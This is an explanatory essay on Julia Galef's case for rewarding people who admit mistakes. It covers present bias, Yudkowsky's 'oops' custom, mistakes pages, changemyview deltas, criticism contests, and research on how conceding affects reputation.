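# Julia Galef's case for praising people who admit they were wrong

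## Why Galef thinks admitting error needs a reward

Julia Galef is an American writer and podcaster who works on how people reason and how they could reason better. She launched the podcast *Rationally Speaking* with Massimo Pigliucci in 2010 and, according to the EA Forum's short biography *Julia Galef*, hosted it alone from 2015. In her book *The Scout Mindset*, published in April 2021, she argues that people cling to mistaken beliefs partly because admitting a mistake hurts immediately, while the benefits come later. She proposes making the admission itself feel good.

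Galef came to the subject through the rationalist community, a movement that formed in about 2007 around the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. Its members studied how human judgement goes wrong and tried to correct their own. The blogger Scott Alexander recalls in his Astral Codex Ten review of her book that by about 2012 most of them had moved on, some to AI and some to effective altruism (using evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible). Galef stayed with the original project. She moved from New York to Berkeley that year and, as Wallace (2021) reports in *58 minutes with … Julia Galef*, founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) with Anna Salamon, Andrew Critch and Michael Smith. The nonprofit ran workshops on making better decisions, and Galef was its president until 2016.

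Galef at first thought she could help people decide better by teaching them the ten most common biases and a five-step procedure for weighing a decision. She described that plan as a mistake in an interview with Dylan Matthews, which Vox published in May 2021 as *The book that changed how I think about thinking*. People who can recite a list of fallacies mostly use it on other people. She came to think the bottleneck is wanting to notice your own errors.

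In *Julia Galef on Openness, Bias, and Rationality*, Galef told the physicist Sean Carroll about a result she calls the graph of despair. Dan Kahan of Yale Law School measured people's scientific knowledge and reasoning, then asked them whether human activity is warming the planet. Among the lowest scorers, liberals and conservatives agreed that it is at about the same rate, which Galef recalled as 30 or 40 percent. Among the top scorers, nearly all the liberals agreed, but only about 20 percent of the conservatives did. Galef doubts some readers' conclusion that clever people are better at fooling themselves. She suspects instead that people who know more science also care more about politics. On either explanation, their knowledge did not protect them from political bias.

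So she turned to motivation, using *scout mindset* for the desire to see things as they are rather than as you wish they were. *Soldier mindset* is the desire to defend what you already believe, or want to believe, against evidence. She took the soldier metaphor from ordinary English, in which people buttress their positions and shoot down arguments. She told Carroll that English also describes changing your mind in terms of defeat. To concede a point is to cede territory, and to admit something is to let it in through the gates. Nobody is a scout or a soldier all the time. The same person may want only the truth about the address of an appointment and then defend a political party against any criticism.

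### Pain now, benefits later

Soldier mindset persists because it benefits people. The *Outline of Galef's "Scout Mindset"*, a chapter-by-chapter digest posted for effective altruists, lists the benefits she describes in chapter 2. Defending a belief can protect your comfort, self-esteem and morale. It can also help you persuade others, look good to them and belong to their group. Arnold Kling, in *Drop Your Intellectual Defenses*, quotes her on image. People silently ask "What kind of person would believe a claim like this" and whether they want to look like that person. Admitting an error puts several of these benefits at risk at once, because it is unpleasant, hurts your pride and may annoy the people who shared the belief.

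None of this yet shows that people defend their beliefs too much. The economist Bryan Caplan's theory of rational irrationality holds that people unconsciously choose about the right amount of self-deception for their own purposes. Galef conceded to Spencer Greenberg (2021), in *Scout and Soldier Mindsets*, that she has little to offer anyone if Caplan is right.

Galef thinks admitting error needs a reward because of present bias, the tendency to give immediate consequences too much weight against later ones. This bias is why people eat the cupcake and put off the essay, and she thinks it affects beliefs too. People feel better immediately if they convince themselves they were right. If they admit they were wrong, they feel a little worse now, while the benefit, a smaller chance of repeating the mistake, comes later and may be hard to notice.

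As a made-up example, suppose that admitting a mistake causes you 10 units of discomfort today but will spare you 30 over the coming year. You should admit it. But if present bias makes you count next year's gains at a quarter of their real size, the 30 shrinks to 7.5, and you go on defending the mistake. If you also feel 5 units of pride when you admit it, the benefit rises to 12.5, which outweighs the discomfort, so you admit it. The pride can be smaller than the discomfort because it only has to make up the 2.5-unit shortfall caused by present bias.

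In chapter 3, Galef adds other harms that people neglect for similar reasons. One false belief tends to require more. Her example is a man who flatters himself about his looks, has to explain why women turn him down, decides that women are shallow, and then has to explain why everybody tells him otherwise. People also undervalue habits. Admitting an error about politics may not benefit you directly, but it is practice for admitting one about your business or your marriage. She also thinks people overestimate the social harm of seeing clearly. If she is right, some of the fear of admitting error is misinformed, and good information would help as well as a reward would.

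In a reply to a reader in a LessWrong discussion of the book, filed under *Chapter 15*, Galef wrote that she had spent months reading the research on motivated reasoning and "thought it was mostly pretty bad". Her confidence comes from elsewhere. For the claim that people should be scouts more often, she points to the argument from present bias, which readers can check for themselves. The argument's weakness is its assumption that the mind discounts the future in the same way when it picks a belief as when it picks a cupcake. People usually know when they are procrastinating, whereas self-deception, as she says herself, happens below awareness. The assumption is plausible, but she offers it as reasoning and not as a finding.

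The argument is easier to see in institutions, where the rewards are visible. In *Julia Galef on making humanity more rational, what EA does wrong*, Robert Wiblin (2017) asked her whether better methods of judgement could improve government decisions. She thought most of the problem was incentives, since members of Congress are not rewarded for accuracy. Wiblin objected that around 90 percent of them win re-election, so they have room to be honest if they want to. Galef replied that even a secure and well-meaning legislator learns very late, if ever, whether a policy worked, while applause or anger comes immediately and depends on how the choice looks. She concluded that there will be strong pressure against accuracy wherever it requires effort or makes people less popular up front and its benefits are distant and uncertain. She saw somewhat more hope in the intelligence agencies, where analysts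 do not have to please the public and some officials were experimenting with forecasting tournaments.

### Pride as the missing reward

Galef proposed her remedy before she wrote the book. Near the end of her February 2016 TEDx talk, *Why you think you're right*, she said that people need to learn "to feel proud instead of ashamed" when they notice they might have been wrong. Scouts, she said, are less likely to think that someone who changes his mind seems weak, and their self-worth does not depend on being right about any particular topic.

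Galef's main example in the talk is Georges Picquart, a French colonel of the 1890s. The army had convicted Alfred Dreyfus, the only Jewish officer of his rank, of selling secrets to Germany. Picquart shared his colleagues' antisemitism and, at first, their belief in Dreyfus's guilt. Then he found that the spying had continued after Dreyfus went to prison, and that another officer's handwriting matched the incriminating memo far better. His superiors explained away both discoveries. Picquart took ten years to clear Dreyfus, and spent part of that time in prison himself for disloyalty. He is an excellent example of scout mindset but a strange choice to illustrate rewarded honesty, because everyone around him punished him for it. His motivation came from within, so his story supports what Galef says about pride but not what she says about the company people keep.

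In the book, Galef develops the advice to feel proud into a theory of identity. Chapter 13 explains how beliefs become part of people's identities, so that criticism of a belief feels like a personal attack. In chapter 15, she applies the same tendency to a *scout identity*, which means taking pride in habits such as admitting error rather than in holding particular beliefs. Someone with this identity gets a small reward each time he concedes a point, because he has just acted like the person he wants to be. Galef described this to Greenberg as a way to "patch the bug" in a psychology that responds mainly to immediate rewards.

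Galef also tries to make admitting error hurt less. In Chapter 10, she treats a changed mind as a routine update rather than a confession. She told Greenberg that two thoughts help her when she is losing an argument. One is that conceding now will make people trust her more the next time. The other comes from *The Curse of Monkey Island*, a computer game in which pirates duel by trading insults. A player who hears a good comeback from one pirate can use it on the next, and Galef tells herself that she can do the same with the argument that has just beaten her. She said these thoughts don't entirely take away the sting, but they make it bearable enough that she can accept the point.

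### The company of people who respect it

It is hard to keep taking pride in admitting mistakes on your own. In chapter 15, Galef writes that few things will change how you think over the medium to long term as much as changing the people you spend time with. She reasons that you can't please everyone, so you may as well try to please people you respect, and that you can choose your role models and whom to follow online. One reader in the LessWrong discussion thought this was much too breezy, and said that avoiding the worst of the internet takes "monastic dedication" when the platforms spread it so well. Another replied that such dedication is possible, since monks exist, and that anyone can delete an account.

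Galef's advice here is for individuals, who will find honesty easier if they seek out people who respect them for it. She says little that directly supports the closely related but stronger claim that communities ought to praise members who admit they were wrong. She comes closest in her interview with Matthews, where she says that "the things that the people around you are rewarding you for" should be things that help you see the world clearly, but even there she is telling one person how to choose an identity. In 2017 she told Wiblin that she wanted to promote a norm among influential people in technology, finance, government and the media, and was hosting dinners to that end, but the norm was curiosity about important questions. In chapter 4 she asks readers whether they have ever rewarded a critic, for example with a promotion. This puts a duty on the person handing out rewards, but the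 reward goes to the critic rather than to the person who admits an error.

The claim that people gain by seeking out honest company needs a different argument from the claim that groups should praise admissions of error. If honest people seek each other out, each of them may be better off while the groups they left go on punishing admissions. To show that a group should change what it praises, you have to show that the group gains by it, but Kling gives a reason to doubt this. He writes that a habit of questioning yourself may serve you well as an individual, while a group that rewards loyalty and stifles dissent may outlast one that doesn't, at least up to a point. Still, somebody has to give the respect that Galef tells her readers to look for. She clearly enjoys giving it, and two of the stories in her book are about people who give it.

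Galef takes her first example from the biologist Richard Dawkins, who told a story from his student years in Oxford's zoology department. Biologists were then arguing over the Golgi apparatus, a structure inside cells that some thought was an illusion produced by their methods of observation. An elderly professor, one of the department's most respected zoologists, was known for holding this view. When a young visiting scholar from the United States gave a talk with new and compelling evidence that the structure was real, people kept stealing glances at the professor. At the end, he walked to the front, shook the visitor's hand, thanked him and said, "I have been wrong these fifteen years." The hall burst into applause. Dawkins says the memory still brings a lump to his throat, and Galef says she has the same reaction when she retells the story.

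This lovely story rests on Dawkins's memory of an event from his youth. Galef's version gives no date and names neither the professor nor the visitor, so it is hard to check. Years of retelling may have changed the wording of the professor's speech in particular. Even if every detail is exact, the professor was already eminent and had less to lose by conceding than a doctoral student would. The applause also came after he had decided to speak, so if it changed anyone's behaviour, it more likely changed that of the students watching, including Dawkins.

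The other story is Galef's own. In 2010 she was following an online argument over whether a blog post was sexist. Its author, Luke Muehlhauser, said he had considered his critics' arguments and still saw nothing wrong with the post, but he also published a list, "Why It's Plausible I'm Wrong", which linked to the best arguments against him and gave his reasons for not accepting them. A few days later, when the debate had passed 1,500 comments across several blogs, he wrote that an argument had convinced him the post was harmful. He had already lost readers who thought the post immoral, and he now expected to lose some who had defended it. "Well, that's too bad," he wrote, "because I do think it was morally wrong." Galef, who did not know him, sent him a message to say how much she appreciated his writing and that he seemed to care what was true, and ten years later they were engaged.

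Few people who retract a blog post can count on that. Galef was impressed that Muehlhauser resisted strong pressure to recant and then changed his mind when he met a strong argument. If he had recanted on the first day to quiet his critics, he would have made the same admission, but she would have had no reason to write to him.

Alexander thinks the last part of the book relies mainly on stories like these. On his reading, Galef has found that clear thinking depends on something close to good character, which nobody can teach in a book, and so *Scout Mindset* "goes with peer pressure." She describes admirable people who changed their minds, including the pastor Joshua Harris and the scientist Bethany Brookshire, then communities that prize doing so, and she shows how much she respects them all. He compares this to a theory of psychotherapy that says people imagine an audience based on the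 people they know, and if those people are a bad influence, so is the audience. A therapist gives the patient a better voice to imagine. Alexander knows and likes both Galef and Muehlhauser, and he recommends them to his readers as voices to imagine.

If he is right, the social reward does not require an audience. A reader with no scouts among his friends can concede a point at work, meet an awkward silence, and still feel that somebody would have approved. This makes Galef's advice much easier to follow, but also harder to tell apart from ordinary conformity, since the reader is still trying to please a group, even if it is a better one.

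### Whether scouts become a tribe

Galef warns that identities make people defensive, yet she tells people to adopt a new one, that of a scout. Matthews pressed her on this in the Vox interview, asking whether people who call themselves scouts might go easy on each other and be smug about criticism from outside. Galef replied that it depends on what you take pride in. Priding yourself on always having the right answer gives you a reason not to notice when you are wrong, but noticing an error is a chance to feel good if you take pride in admitting mistakes and in telling apart what you are sure of from what you half believe.

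Matthews wasn't satisfied, and he offered himself as the counterexample. He is an effective altruist, and effective altruists pride themselves on using reason and evidence carefully. Yet when critical coverage of Scott Alexander appeared a few months earlier, he objected to its substance but also felt an instinct, which he said scared him, that Alexander was "one of us" and needed protecting.

Galef suggested that before asking whether a criticism of your group is true, you imagine that it is and ask how bad that would be. She pictures what she would post on Twitter to acknowledge that the critics had a point, usually finds that she could live with it, and only then considers whether they are right. This is sensible advice for someone who has already noticed himself bristling, as Matthews had, but it doesn't explain why a scout identity would make people bristle less often. Even if each person's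 pride is in their own habits, people who admire the same habit still form a group and can become loyal to each other. Galef says in chapter 13 that feeling proud and feeling embattled turn a belief into an identity, and a community that is proud of its honesty and under attack in the press feels both.

She has a better answer in chapter 4, where she writes that thinking of yourself as fair-minded proves nothing and that the test is whether you can name times when you changed your mind or told someone else they were right. A scout who holds himself to that can't rely on membership alone. One could also apply the test to Matthews's worry by asking him to name times when he told a critic of effective altruism that the critic was right.

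## Saying "oops" and other customs for admitting error

Rationalists had a custom for admitting error long before Galef's book. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose blog posts gave the movement much of its vocabulary, proposed it in 2007 in *The Importance of Saying "Oops"*. The custom is to admit a serious mistake fully as soon as you discover it, first of all to yourself.

Yudkowsky's example is Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. By his account, its executives never admitted to a large mistake. When a disaster forced them to change a policy, they called the old one a good idea that hadn't worked out and asked how to hide the loss. After the bankruptcy, Jeff Skilling, who had briefly been chief executive, ignored his lawyers' advice to stay silent and told Congress that Enron had been a great company. Yudkowsky concludes that people who admit only small errors will make only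 small changes. Enron is awkward evidence for this, because a jury later convicted Skilling of fraud, and an executive who hides losses from investors may know that he has made a mistake.

The essay's better evidence is Yudkowsky's own experience. Looking back on a large mistake, he saw that he had given it up in tiny steps, admitting as little as possible each time. He writes that he could have moved much faster if he had "simply screamed Oops!" He partly blames the ideals he had absorbed from science and science fiction. He learned from them that an honest thinker eventually concedes, once the evidence is overwhelming, but he learned little about how quickly to do it.

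Changing your mind quickly can also be a mistake. A founder who gives up after three investors turn her down may have been right about the company. Weak evidence justifies only a small change of mind. Galef's chapter 10 praises superforecasters, people with exceptional records at predicting events, for constantly revising their views in small ways. Those revisions are appropriate when a forecaster has learned only a little. Yudkowsky condemns a similar-looking habit, in which someone who already has enough evidence to abandon a belief gives it up gradually. One way to notice this habit in yourself is to ask whether you can predict your next revision. Someone who has lowered their confidence five times in a row and expects to lower it again next week already has reason to lower it now.

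### Whether to be proud of it

Yudkowsky also seems to directly contradict Galef, who recommends feeling proud of admitting errors. He warns, "Do not indulge in drama and become proud of admitting errors," and says it is better to get things right the first time. The LessWrong Wiki's old entry for *Oops* repeats the warning.

Galef and Yudkowsky are mostly worried about different people. Galef has in mind someone who would rather keep defending a mistake than feel bad for a short time. Yudkowsky is warning someone who has come to enjoy confessing and may forget that the error did any harm. He does offer the reluctant person an incentive, which is that one large loss hurts less than many small ones. But this incentive fails against present bias. Suppose a full admission causes you 10 units of discomfort today, while conceding in five stages causes 4 units each time, or 20 in total. If you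 count future discomfort at a quarter of its real size, the four later stages feel like 4 units instead of 16. Conceding in stages then feels like 8 units in total, so you choose it. Taking pride in admitting error, as Galef suggests, could make the full admission more appealing again.

The amount of pride matters too. If admitting a mistake gives you 5 units of pride and 10 of discomfort, you have no reason to make mistakes just to admit them. You might if the reward outweighed the discomfort, which is more likely when a crowd is applauding than when you are privately pleased with yourself. So Yudkowsky's warning is a weak objection to Galef's advice to individuals, but a serious one to public praise within communities.

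Luke Muehlhauser, whose change of mind about a blog post impressed Galef, met a version of this objection on LessWrong. In *Where do I most obviously still need to say "oops"?*, he reported Yudkowsky's remark that failing to say "oops" was the most common error on the site. Muehlhauser thought he was pretty good at saying it. He wrote "Oops, fixed, thanks" so often that he had once suggested an abbreviation, and he invited readers to name issues on which he still needed to concede. The request was public, and it made him look open-minded whether or not anyone found an error.

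One reader replied that Muehlhauser's repeated requests for feedback, with links showing how well he took correction, gave an impression of "heavy signalling". The reader thought it was a useful trick to replace pride in never being wrong with pride in admitting error, but said this was still a different goal from being right. The reader could not find a case in which the signalling had kept Muehlhauser from the truth. The more practical complaint was that people who notice a mistake usually say so without being asked, and that when someone asks them for criticism, they hunt for a trivial fault, invent one or pay a compliment. Several other replies were indeed compliments, and much of the thread turned into an argument about whether LessWrong punished dissent.

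### "Updating" instead of "admitting a mistake"

Galef would remove most of the drama from admitting error by calling it an "update". Skeptic (2021), introducing a podcast interview with her, quotes her as saying, "An update is routine. Low-key." The term comes from Bayesian reasoning, in which you assign a probability to a belief and revise it when you learn something new.

Suppose you are 90 percent sure that a policing policy reduces crime, then read a careful study that found no effect and drop to 70 percent. You haven't made a mistake, because even if your confidence is well judged, about one in ten of the things you believe at 90 percent will turn out to be false, and you can't know in advance which. Alexander uses the same two figures in his review and adds that going from 90 to 70 percent is no more or less embarrassing than going from 60 to 40.

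The two changes look very different to other people, though. Someone who goes from 60 to 40 percent has switched sides, while someone who goes from 90 to 70 still thinks the policy works. Yet the second person needed stronger evidence. Her odds fell from 9:1 to 7:3, which takes evidence nearly four times as likely if the belief is false as if it is true. The person who switched sides needed a ratio of only 2.25. A community that notices only reversals will therefore miss some of the larger responses to evidence.

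But the word "update" leaves out how you came to hold the belief. Perhaps you were 90 percent sure because you had read a headline and never opened the study. Seventy percent may now be the right number, but you still have the habit of trusting headlines. This is the case Yudkowsky cares about. He wants people to say "I've been a fool," and complains that they instead protect their pride by saying they were right in principle, and so make the same mistake again.

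According to the *Outline of Galef's "Scout Mindset"*, the same chapter contrasts people who make excuses such as "I Was Almost Right" with superforecasters, who ask what the error teaches them about their method. Galef also thinks that an error in a subject you don't care about can teach you something about your judgement in general. Someone who asks those questions loses little by calling the result an update. But people can easily adopt the word without asking the questions, and it makes carelessness sound like bad luck. If the carelessness hurt somebody, you also owe them an apology.

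### Public lists of mistakes

The programmer Dan Luu separates carelessness from bad luck by publishing a list of the serious errors on his blog, sorted by cause (Luu 2021). The "Blunder" category includes a 2024 post in which he divided the wrong way round and got a percentage wrong by several orders of magnitude. "Errors in retrospect" includes a case where he underestimated what he could earn from readers' donations, which he thinks was a less obvious mistake. The most useful entry concerns a 2022 post on futurists' predictions, in which he misread another writer's summary of a report. The mistake didn't change his conclusion, but he remembers being unsure of his reading and publishing in a hurry anyway, which he calls a very bad habit.

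Anyone who reads the blog can see the list, and Luu may gain some trust from it. He also credits by name people who caught his errors. He leaves out typos and small slips because a complete list would bore readers and take too long to keep.

Organisations do this on a larger scale. GiveWell, a nonprofit that researches charities and recommends where to donate, has a mistakes page that it last updated in November 2025. The page describes 11 major issues and 32 smaller ones, including spreadsheet errors that sent extra money to one charity and poor training that left staff vulnerable to a crypto scam. GiveWell tries to include preventable mistakes that may have affected its decisions and taught it something, especially those that might make donors reconsider giving. It leaves out mistakes that mainly reduced its productivity or growth.

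The longest-running entry lets donors compare GiveWell's promise with the result, which a single admission can't do, and this makes it much more than a show of humility. In 2018 GiveWell admitted that it had failed to publish most of its research on possible programmes since 2016, and said it planned to make progress in 2020. In 2023 it acknowledged that it had posted no update in 2020 and described what it had done since. The November 2025 update reports that GiveWell had nearly doubled the amount it published in a year, but that 22 grant pages were still unpublished more than three months after the grants were approved, including eight for grants approved more than six months earlier.

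A mistakes page is of little use to someone who reads only the original claim. GiveWell has partly addressed this by attaching corrections to the claims themselves. In April 2024 it added a note to an old blog post about celebrated charities it didn't recommend, saying that the post's tone failed to convey its uncertainty. At the top of *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks*, a review of past grants, GiveWell says that it found an error in its impact estimates twelve days after publication and then rechecked both of the reviews involved.

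Other groups have copied the custom, with varying diligence. Giving Green recommends climate charities, and its *Our Mistakes* (2022) credits other effective altruist organisations as its inspiration. The July 2025 version admits that the group was slow to pay out grants it had announced in late 2024. Giving What We Can encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, and its *Our mistakes* dates from April 2023. It sensibly tells readers to look at the organisation's work directly as well. An organisation chooses what goes on its own list, and if the list is old, readers can't tell whether the organisation has stopped making mistakes or stopped recording them.

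### Deltas and reactions

A mistakes page mainly credits the person who admits an error, while the forum r/changemyview credits the person who changes someone else's mind. Kal Turnbull, a Scottish teenager, founded it on Reddit in 2013, and by March 2026 it had about 1.1 million visitors a week. Alexander notes that Galef's book includes it among her model communities. Users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their view, they answer with a delta, the mathematical symbol for change.

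The forum's rule, as The Next Web (2019) quotes it, requires "an explanation of the change" and applies to any reader whose view has changed, not just the person who wrote the original post. A program called DeltaBot counts the deltas and updates a public leaderboard of the people who earned them. In a comment on Econlib's *Change My View* (2015), one of the forum's moderators said that the explanation had to be about 200 characters long and that nobody could award a delta to the author of the original post.

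So the person who concedes does the writing, while the person who persuaded him rises on the leaderboard. *I understand your perspective* (2026), a study of persuasion on the forum, likewise describes the delta as a reward for the successful commenter. This is almost the reverse of the custom Galef admires. In her two stories, the applause went to the Oxford zoologist and her own message went to Muehlhauser, not to the people who had convinced them.

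A delta may still make conceding easier, because it gives the loser something gracious to do on a forum where everyone knows he came to have his view challenged. A LessWrong user who wanted the site to adopt the system argued in *Suggestion* that deltas reward persuasive comments and encourage others to admit they've changed their minds. The second effect is plausible, but the user offered no evidence for it. The same post proposed big and little deltas for big and little changes, which would fix a defect in the system. *Change My View?* (2026) distinguishes full reversals from modified views and from concessions of a good point, and says that a yes-or-no delta almost certainly understates smaller shifts. Someone whose confidence has dropped from 90 to 70 percent may not think the change deserves a delta.

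LessWrong now has a quicker way for readers to admit they were wrong, by attaching small labelled symbols, called reactions, to one another's comments. An early proposal, *FB/Discord Style Reacts*, included a label for a comment that had changed the reader's mind, to improve the "reward signal" for good comments. *LessWrong Reacts* lists the current set, which has a delta for "Changed My Mind" and a separate symbol for a change on one particular point, so a reader can concede part of an argument without seeming to concede all of it. A reader who clicks on the delta concedes under his own name, and LessWrong called the symbols "Names-attached reactions" when it extended the trial to ordinary discussions. Unlike on r/changemyview, he doesn't have to explain what changed.

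LessWrong also has an "Oops!" reaction for admitting a mistake and a "Scout Mindset" reaction for praising someone who concedes. The second credits Galef's book and, of all these customs, comes closest to what she did when she wrote to Muehlhauser, though a click is a much smaller reward than a letter from a stranger.

### Prizes for critics

Effective altruists have gone further and paid their critics. In 2022 they held a contest for criticism of their movement. According to *Announcing a contest*, the FTX Future Fund's regranting programme provided money and the Centre for Effective Altruism provided support. The contest drew 341 entries, and the judges gave $120,000 to the best 31. *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest* praised the organisers for paying for public criticism at all and for suggesting that they would reward entries that changed people's minds. But its author worried that the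 contest might let people believe a deeper kind of criticism had taken place when it hadn't.

GiveWell ran its own Change Our Mind Contest that autumn, asking for critiques of its estimates of how much good each charity does per dollar. It received 49 entries and awarded two first prizes of $20,000, eight honourable mentions of $5,000 and $500 to each of the other 39. A researcher logged 100 suggestions so that staff could track their response to each. One first-prize entry, on water treatment, was likely to change GiveWell's estimate for a programme by about 5 to 10 percent. The other, on uncertainty, might change its methods more broadly. When it announced the winners, GiveWell thought the contest might move money between programmes but probably wouldn't add or remove any recommended charity.

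The critique that inspired the contest may have had a larger effect. In July 2022, before GiveWell offered any prize, three researchers at the Happier Lives Institute argued that GiveWell was overestimating how long the benefits of deworming children last. GiveWell expected to lower its estimate for deworming by 10 to 30 percent as a result, a change it thought would have influenced $2 million to $8 million of funding. It gave the institute $20,000. This fits what the LessWrong reader told Muehlhauser about people who notice mistakes, though one case isn't enough to show whether unsolicited criticism is generally better.

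Unlike a delta, a prize can also go to a critic who hasn't changed anybody's mind. GiveWell, for example, said it didn't agree with everything in the winning entries. The prize money goes to the critic, and the researcher who has to correct the estimate gets none of it.

The critic's reputation matters as well. Many of the top-voted harsh critiques on the Effective Altruism Forum are by prominent members of the movement, such as Alexander and Holden Karnofsky, one of GiveWell's founders. Readers would probably be less receptive to the same words from someone less famous, and effective altruists take criticism much better from people who know their jargon and customs. An outsider who has found a real error may therefore have a harder time getting anyone to admit it.

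## What admitting error does to a reputation

If admitting a mistake does little harm to your reputation, a small reward may offset that harm. Galef thinks people overestimate the harm, and one of her examples is a science writer who had been wrong in front of a very large audience.

In 2018 Bethany Brookshire received replies from two scientists she had asked for interviews. The man had written "Dear Ms. Brookshire" and the woman "Dear Dr Brookshire". This felt like a pattern, so she tweeted about it, and the tweet went viral. As it spread she became uneasy and checked two years of her emails. According to Graph Paper Diaries' *Praiseworthy Wrongness* (2018), only 7 percent of her correspondents had called her "Dr", and the men had done so slightly more often than the women. She published the count under the title "I Went Viral. I Was Wrong", and Alexander writes in his Astral Codex Ten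 review that readers generally received it well.

The blogger at Graph Paper Diaries particularly admired Brookshire because nobody had caught her error, and nobody could have, since only she had access to her emails. It also means she would have lost nothing by staying silent. Neither writer says how many people saw the tweet or how many saw the correction, and plenty of people may still believe the tweet.

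At 21, Joshua Harris wrote *I Kissed Dating Goodbye*, which urged young Christians not to date before marriage, and it became a hit among evangelicals. Over the years, readers told him that the book had hurt them, and two decades later he retracted it. Those who had organised their youth around his advice could be glad that he had changed his mind and still be angry that it took him twenty years, while readers who still believed in the book could resent him for disowning it.

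We can't tell from stories like these whether admitting error helps a person's reputation, because Galef chose them to inspire people. Elassad's *10 Times Scientists Admitted They Were Wrong* includes more of them. Andrew Lyne, for example, had announced in *Nature* that he had found a planet orbiting a pulsar. While preparing for a conference, he discovered that he had not properly corrected for the Earth's orbit and that the planet didn't exist. He told the conference, and the audience gave him a standing ovation. But if a hundred scientists made announcements like this and ninety-five were met with embarrassed silence, a writer could still fill a list from the other five. To learn whether admitting error helps, you have to compare people who admit an error with similar people who don't.

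### When everyone already knows

Psychologists had a good reason to compare scientists who admit error with those who stand by their findings in the 2010s, when many of the field's published findings did not hold up in repeat experiments. In *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015) recruited 281 published scientists online, most of them psychologists. Each imagined that an independent lab had tried twice to replicate a finding, failed both times and published the result. For half of them the finding was one of their own that they were proud of, and for the other half it was somebody else's. In the scenario, the original scientist then posted either that "it looks like I was wrong about the effect" or that they still thought it was real.

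The participants answered 15 questions about the scientist's reputation on a five-point scale, where a higher score meant a worse reputation. When they judged somebody else, the average score was 2.09 if he admitted the error and 2.38 if he didn't. His admission made them less likely to suspect that he had used questionable methods in the original study, and they thought him a better scientist. It made no clear difference to their answers to social questions, such as whether they would want to collaborate with him.

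The scientists who imagined a failure of their own expected an average score of 2.87, while those judging another scientist gave 2.24. Fetterman and Sassenberg conclude that scientists overestimate the damage. This supports Galef less than it seems to, because the scientists imagining their own failure expected nearly the same score whether they conceded (2.85) or not (2.90). They feared the failed replication itself, and on most measures they didn't think admitting the error would make the damage better or worse. The clear exception was the original study, which they correctly expected colleagues to judge less harshly if they admitted the error. They also tended to think an admission would make colleagues more suspicious of their other work, while the scientists judging somebody else tended to be less suspicious after an admission, but neither difference was statistically significant on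 its own.

It is also easy to be generous to an imaginary colleague in a five-minute survey. Many of the participants came from Twitter, and Fetterman and Sassenberg point out that scientists there may have been unusually keen on replication. Ashburn-Nardo, Moss-Racusin and colleagues (2022), in *The Reproducibility Movement in Psychology*, found that the public is less forgiving. They gave 360 working adults, and later a group of students, a news story in which another team repeated a psychologist's study and either confirmed the finding or failed to. Both groups thought much worse of the psychologist when the replication failed. So being wrong in public seems to do a lot of harm to a reputation, and admitting the error seems to repair a little of it.

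Investors may value a concession more than a refusal to back down. *The self-presentational consequences of upholding one's stance in spite of the evidence* (John, Jeong and colleagues, 2019) studied 84 founders at an American pitch competition. Investors questioned each founder for two minutes and sometimes presented facts that contradicted the pitch. Only 20 founders backed down. From the paper's odds ratio of 5.87, one can work out that 11 of those 20 (55 percent) reached the final, compared with 11 of the other 64 (17 percent).

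Founders who concede a point may simply be better founders. To rule this out, John and colleagues asked 311 people online to imagine that they were investors. In the scenario, a moderator pointed out that an entrepreneur had left labour costs out of his projected profits. Some participants read that he corrected the figure, and others that he insisted he was right. Their willingness to advance him averaged 4.95 on a seven-point scale when he corrected it and 3.45 when he didn't.

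Some readers will distrust this paper because one of its four authors is Francesca Gino. In *Data Falsificada (Part 4)*, Uri, Joe and Leif (2023) completed a series on their blog, Data Colada, that presented evidence of data tampering in four other papers she had co-authored. They added that, as far as they knew, none of her co-authors had helped collect the data. Journals have retracted all four, and Uri and colleagues later reported that Gino was suing them and Harvard University. The Many Co-Authors project asked her 143 co-authors where the data in their joint papers came from, but it posts their answers without vetting them. None of this is evidence against the experiments on backing down, but it makes an independent replication more valuable than usual.

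More generally, all these comparisons begin after the error has come out. The failed replication is already on a blog, or the moderator has mentioned the labour costs. The experiments suggest that conceding is better than denying once that has happened. They can't show that someone in Brookshire's position, whose mistake only she could discover, will do better by speaking up than by saying nothing.

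### Who is watching, and why you changed your mind

In experiments in the 1970s, Robert Cialdini and his colleagues had people watch someone give way in a brief argument. As Fetterman and Sassenberg recount, the persuader thought better of the person who yielded, but the onlookers thought worse. So if you concede to someone in front of a crowd, you may not be able to judge the crowd's opinion of you from his.

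John and colleagues suspect that the subject of the argument mattered. Cialdini's arguments had no right answer, so whoever gave way may have seemed to lose a contest of wits. To test this, they showed 645 people someone's answer to whether capital punishment deters crime. In one version, the answerer then saw a study that contradicted the answer. Observers rated answerers who changed their minds 4.72 on average for good judgement, and those who didn't 3.81. In the other version, the question asked for a "personal opinion", and the answerer learned only that one stranger had answered differently. The pattern reversed, with averages of 3.74 for changing and 4.60 for holding firm.

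John and colleagues describe this as a difference between facts and opinions, but whether executions deter crime is a factual question in both versions. The more important difference was probably people's reason for changing their minds, since one stranger's vote is a bad reason to do so. If so, observers respected people for responding to evidence and looked down on them for giving in to pressure. Galef made the same distinction when she admired Muehlhauser for resisting pressure and then yielding to an argument.

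In both versions, people who changed their minds looked much less confident than people who didn't, with ratings of 3.17 and 5.65. How much this matters depends on what the audience wants from you. In another of the experiments, 186 participants chose between two job candidates who had taken part in a debate. Both candidates had heard facts that contradicted their positions, but only one had changed his mind. Of the participants who wanted an engineer, 73 percent chose him, compared with 49 percent of those who wanted a motivational speaker. In a further study, backing down helped judges more than it helped politicians.

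Politicians face an additional problem because they often defend their positions on moral grounds. Kreps, Laurin and Merritt (2017), in *Hypocritical Flip-Flop, or Courageous Evolution?*, examined what happens when a leader abandons such a position. In one of their 15 studies, described by Fradera (2018) in *Political and business leaders who change their moral stance*, nearly 800 people read about a member of Congress who took a position on the death penalty or same-sex marriage and later switched sides. In some versions the politician first gave a practical reason, such as the cost of changing the system, and in others the politician said it was a matter of justice.

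Participants thought politicians who changed a position they had first justified with a moral reason were more hypocritical, less effective and less worthy of support than those who had first given a practical reason, and no braver. Even participants who agreed with the new position thought the change was hypocritical, though slightly less so. The effect was modest and didn't appear in every study, but a pooled analysis of nearly 6,000 people supported it.

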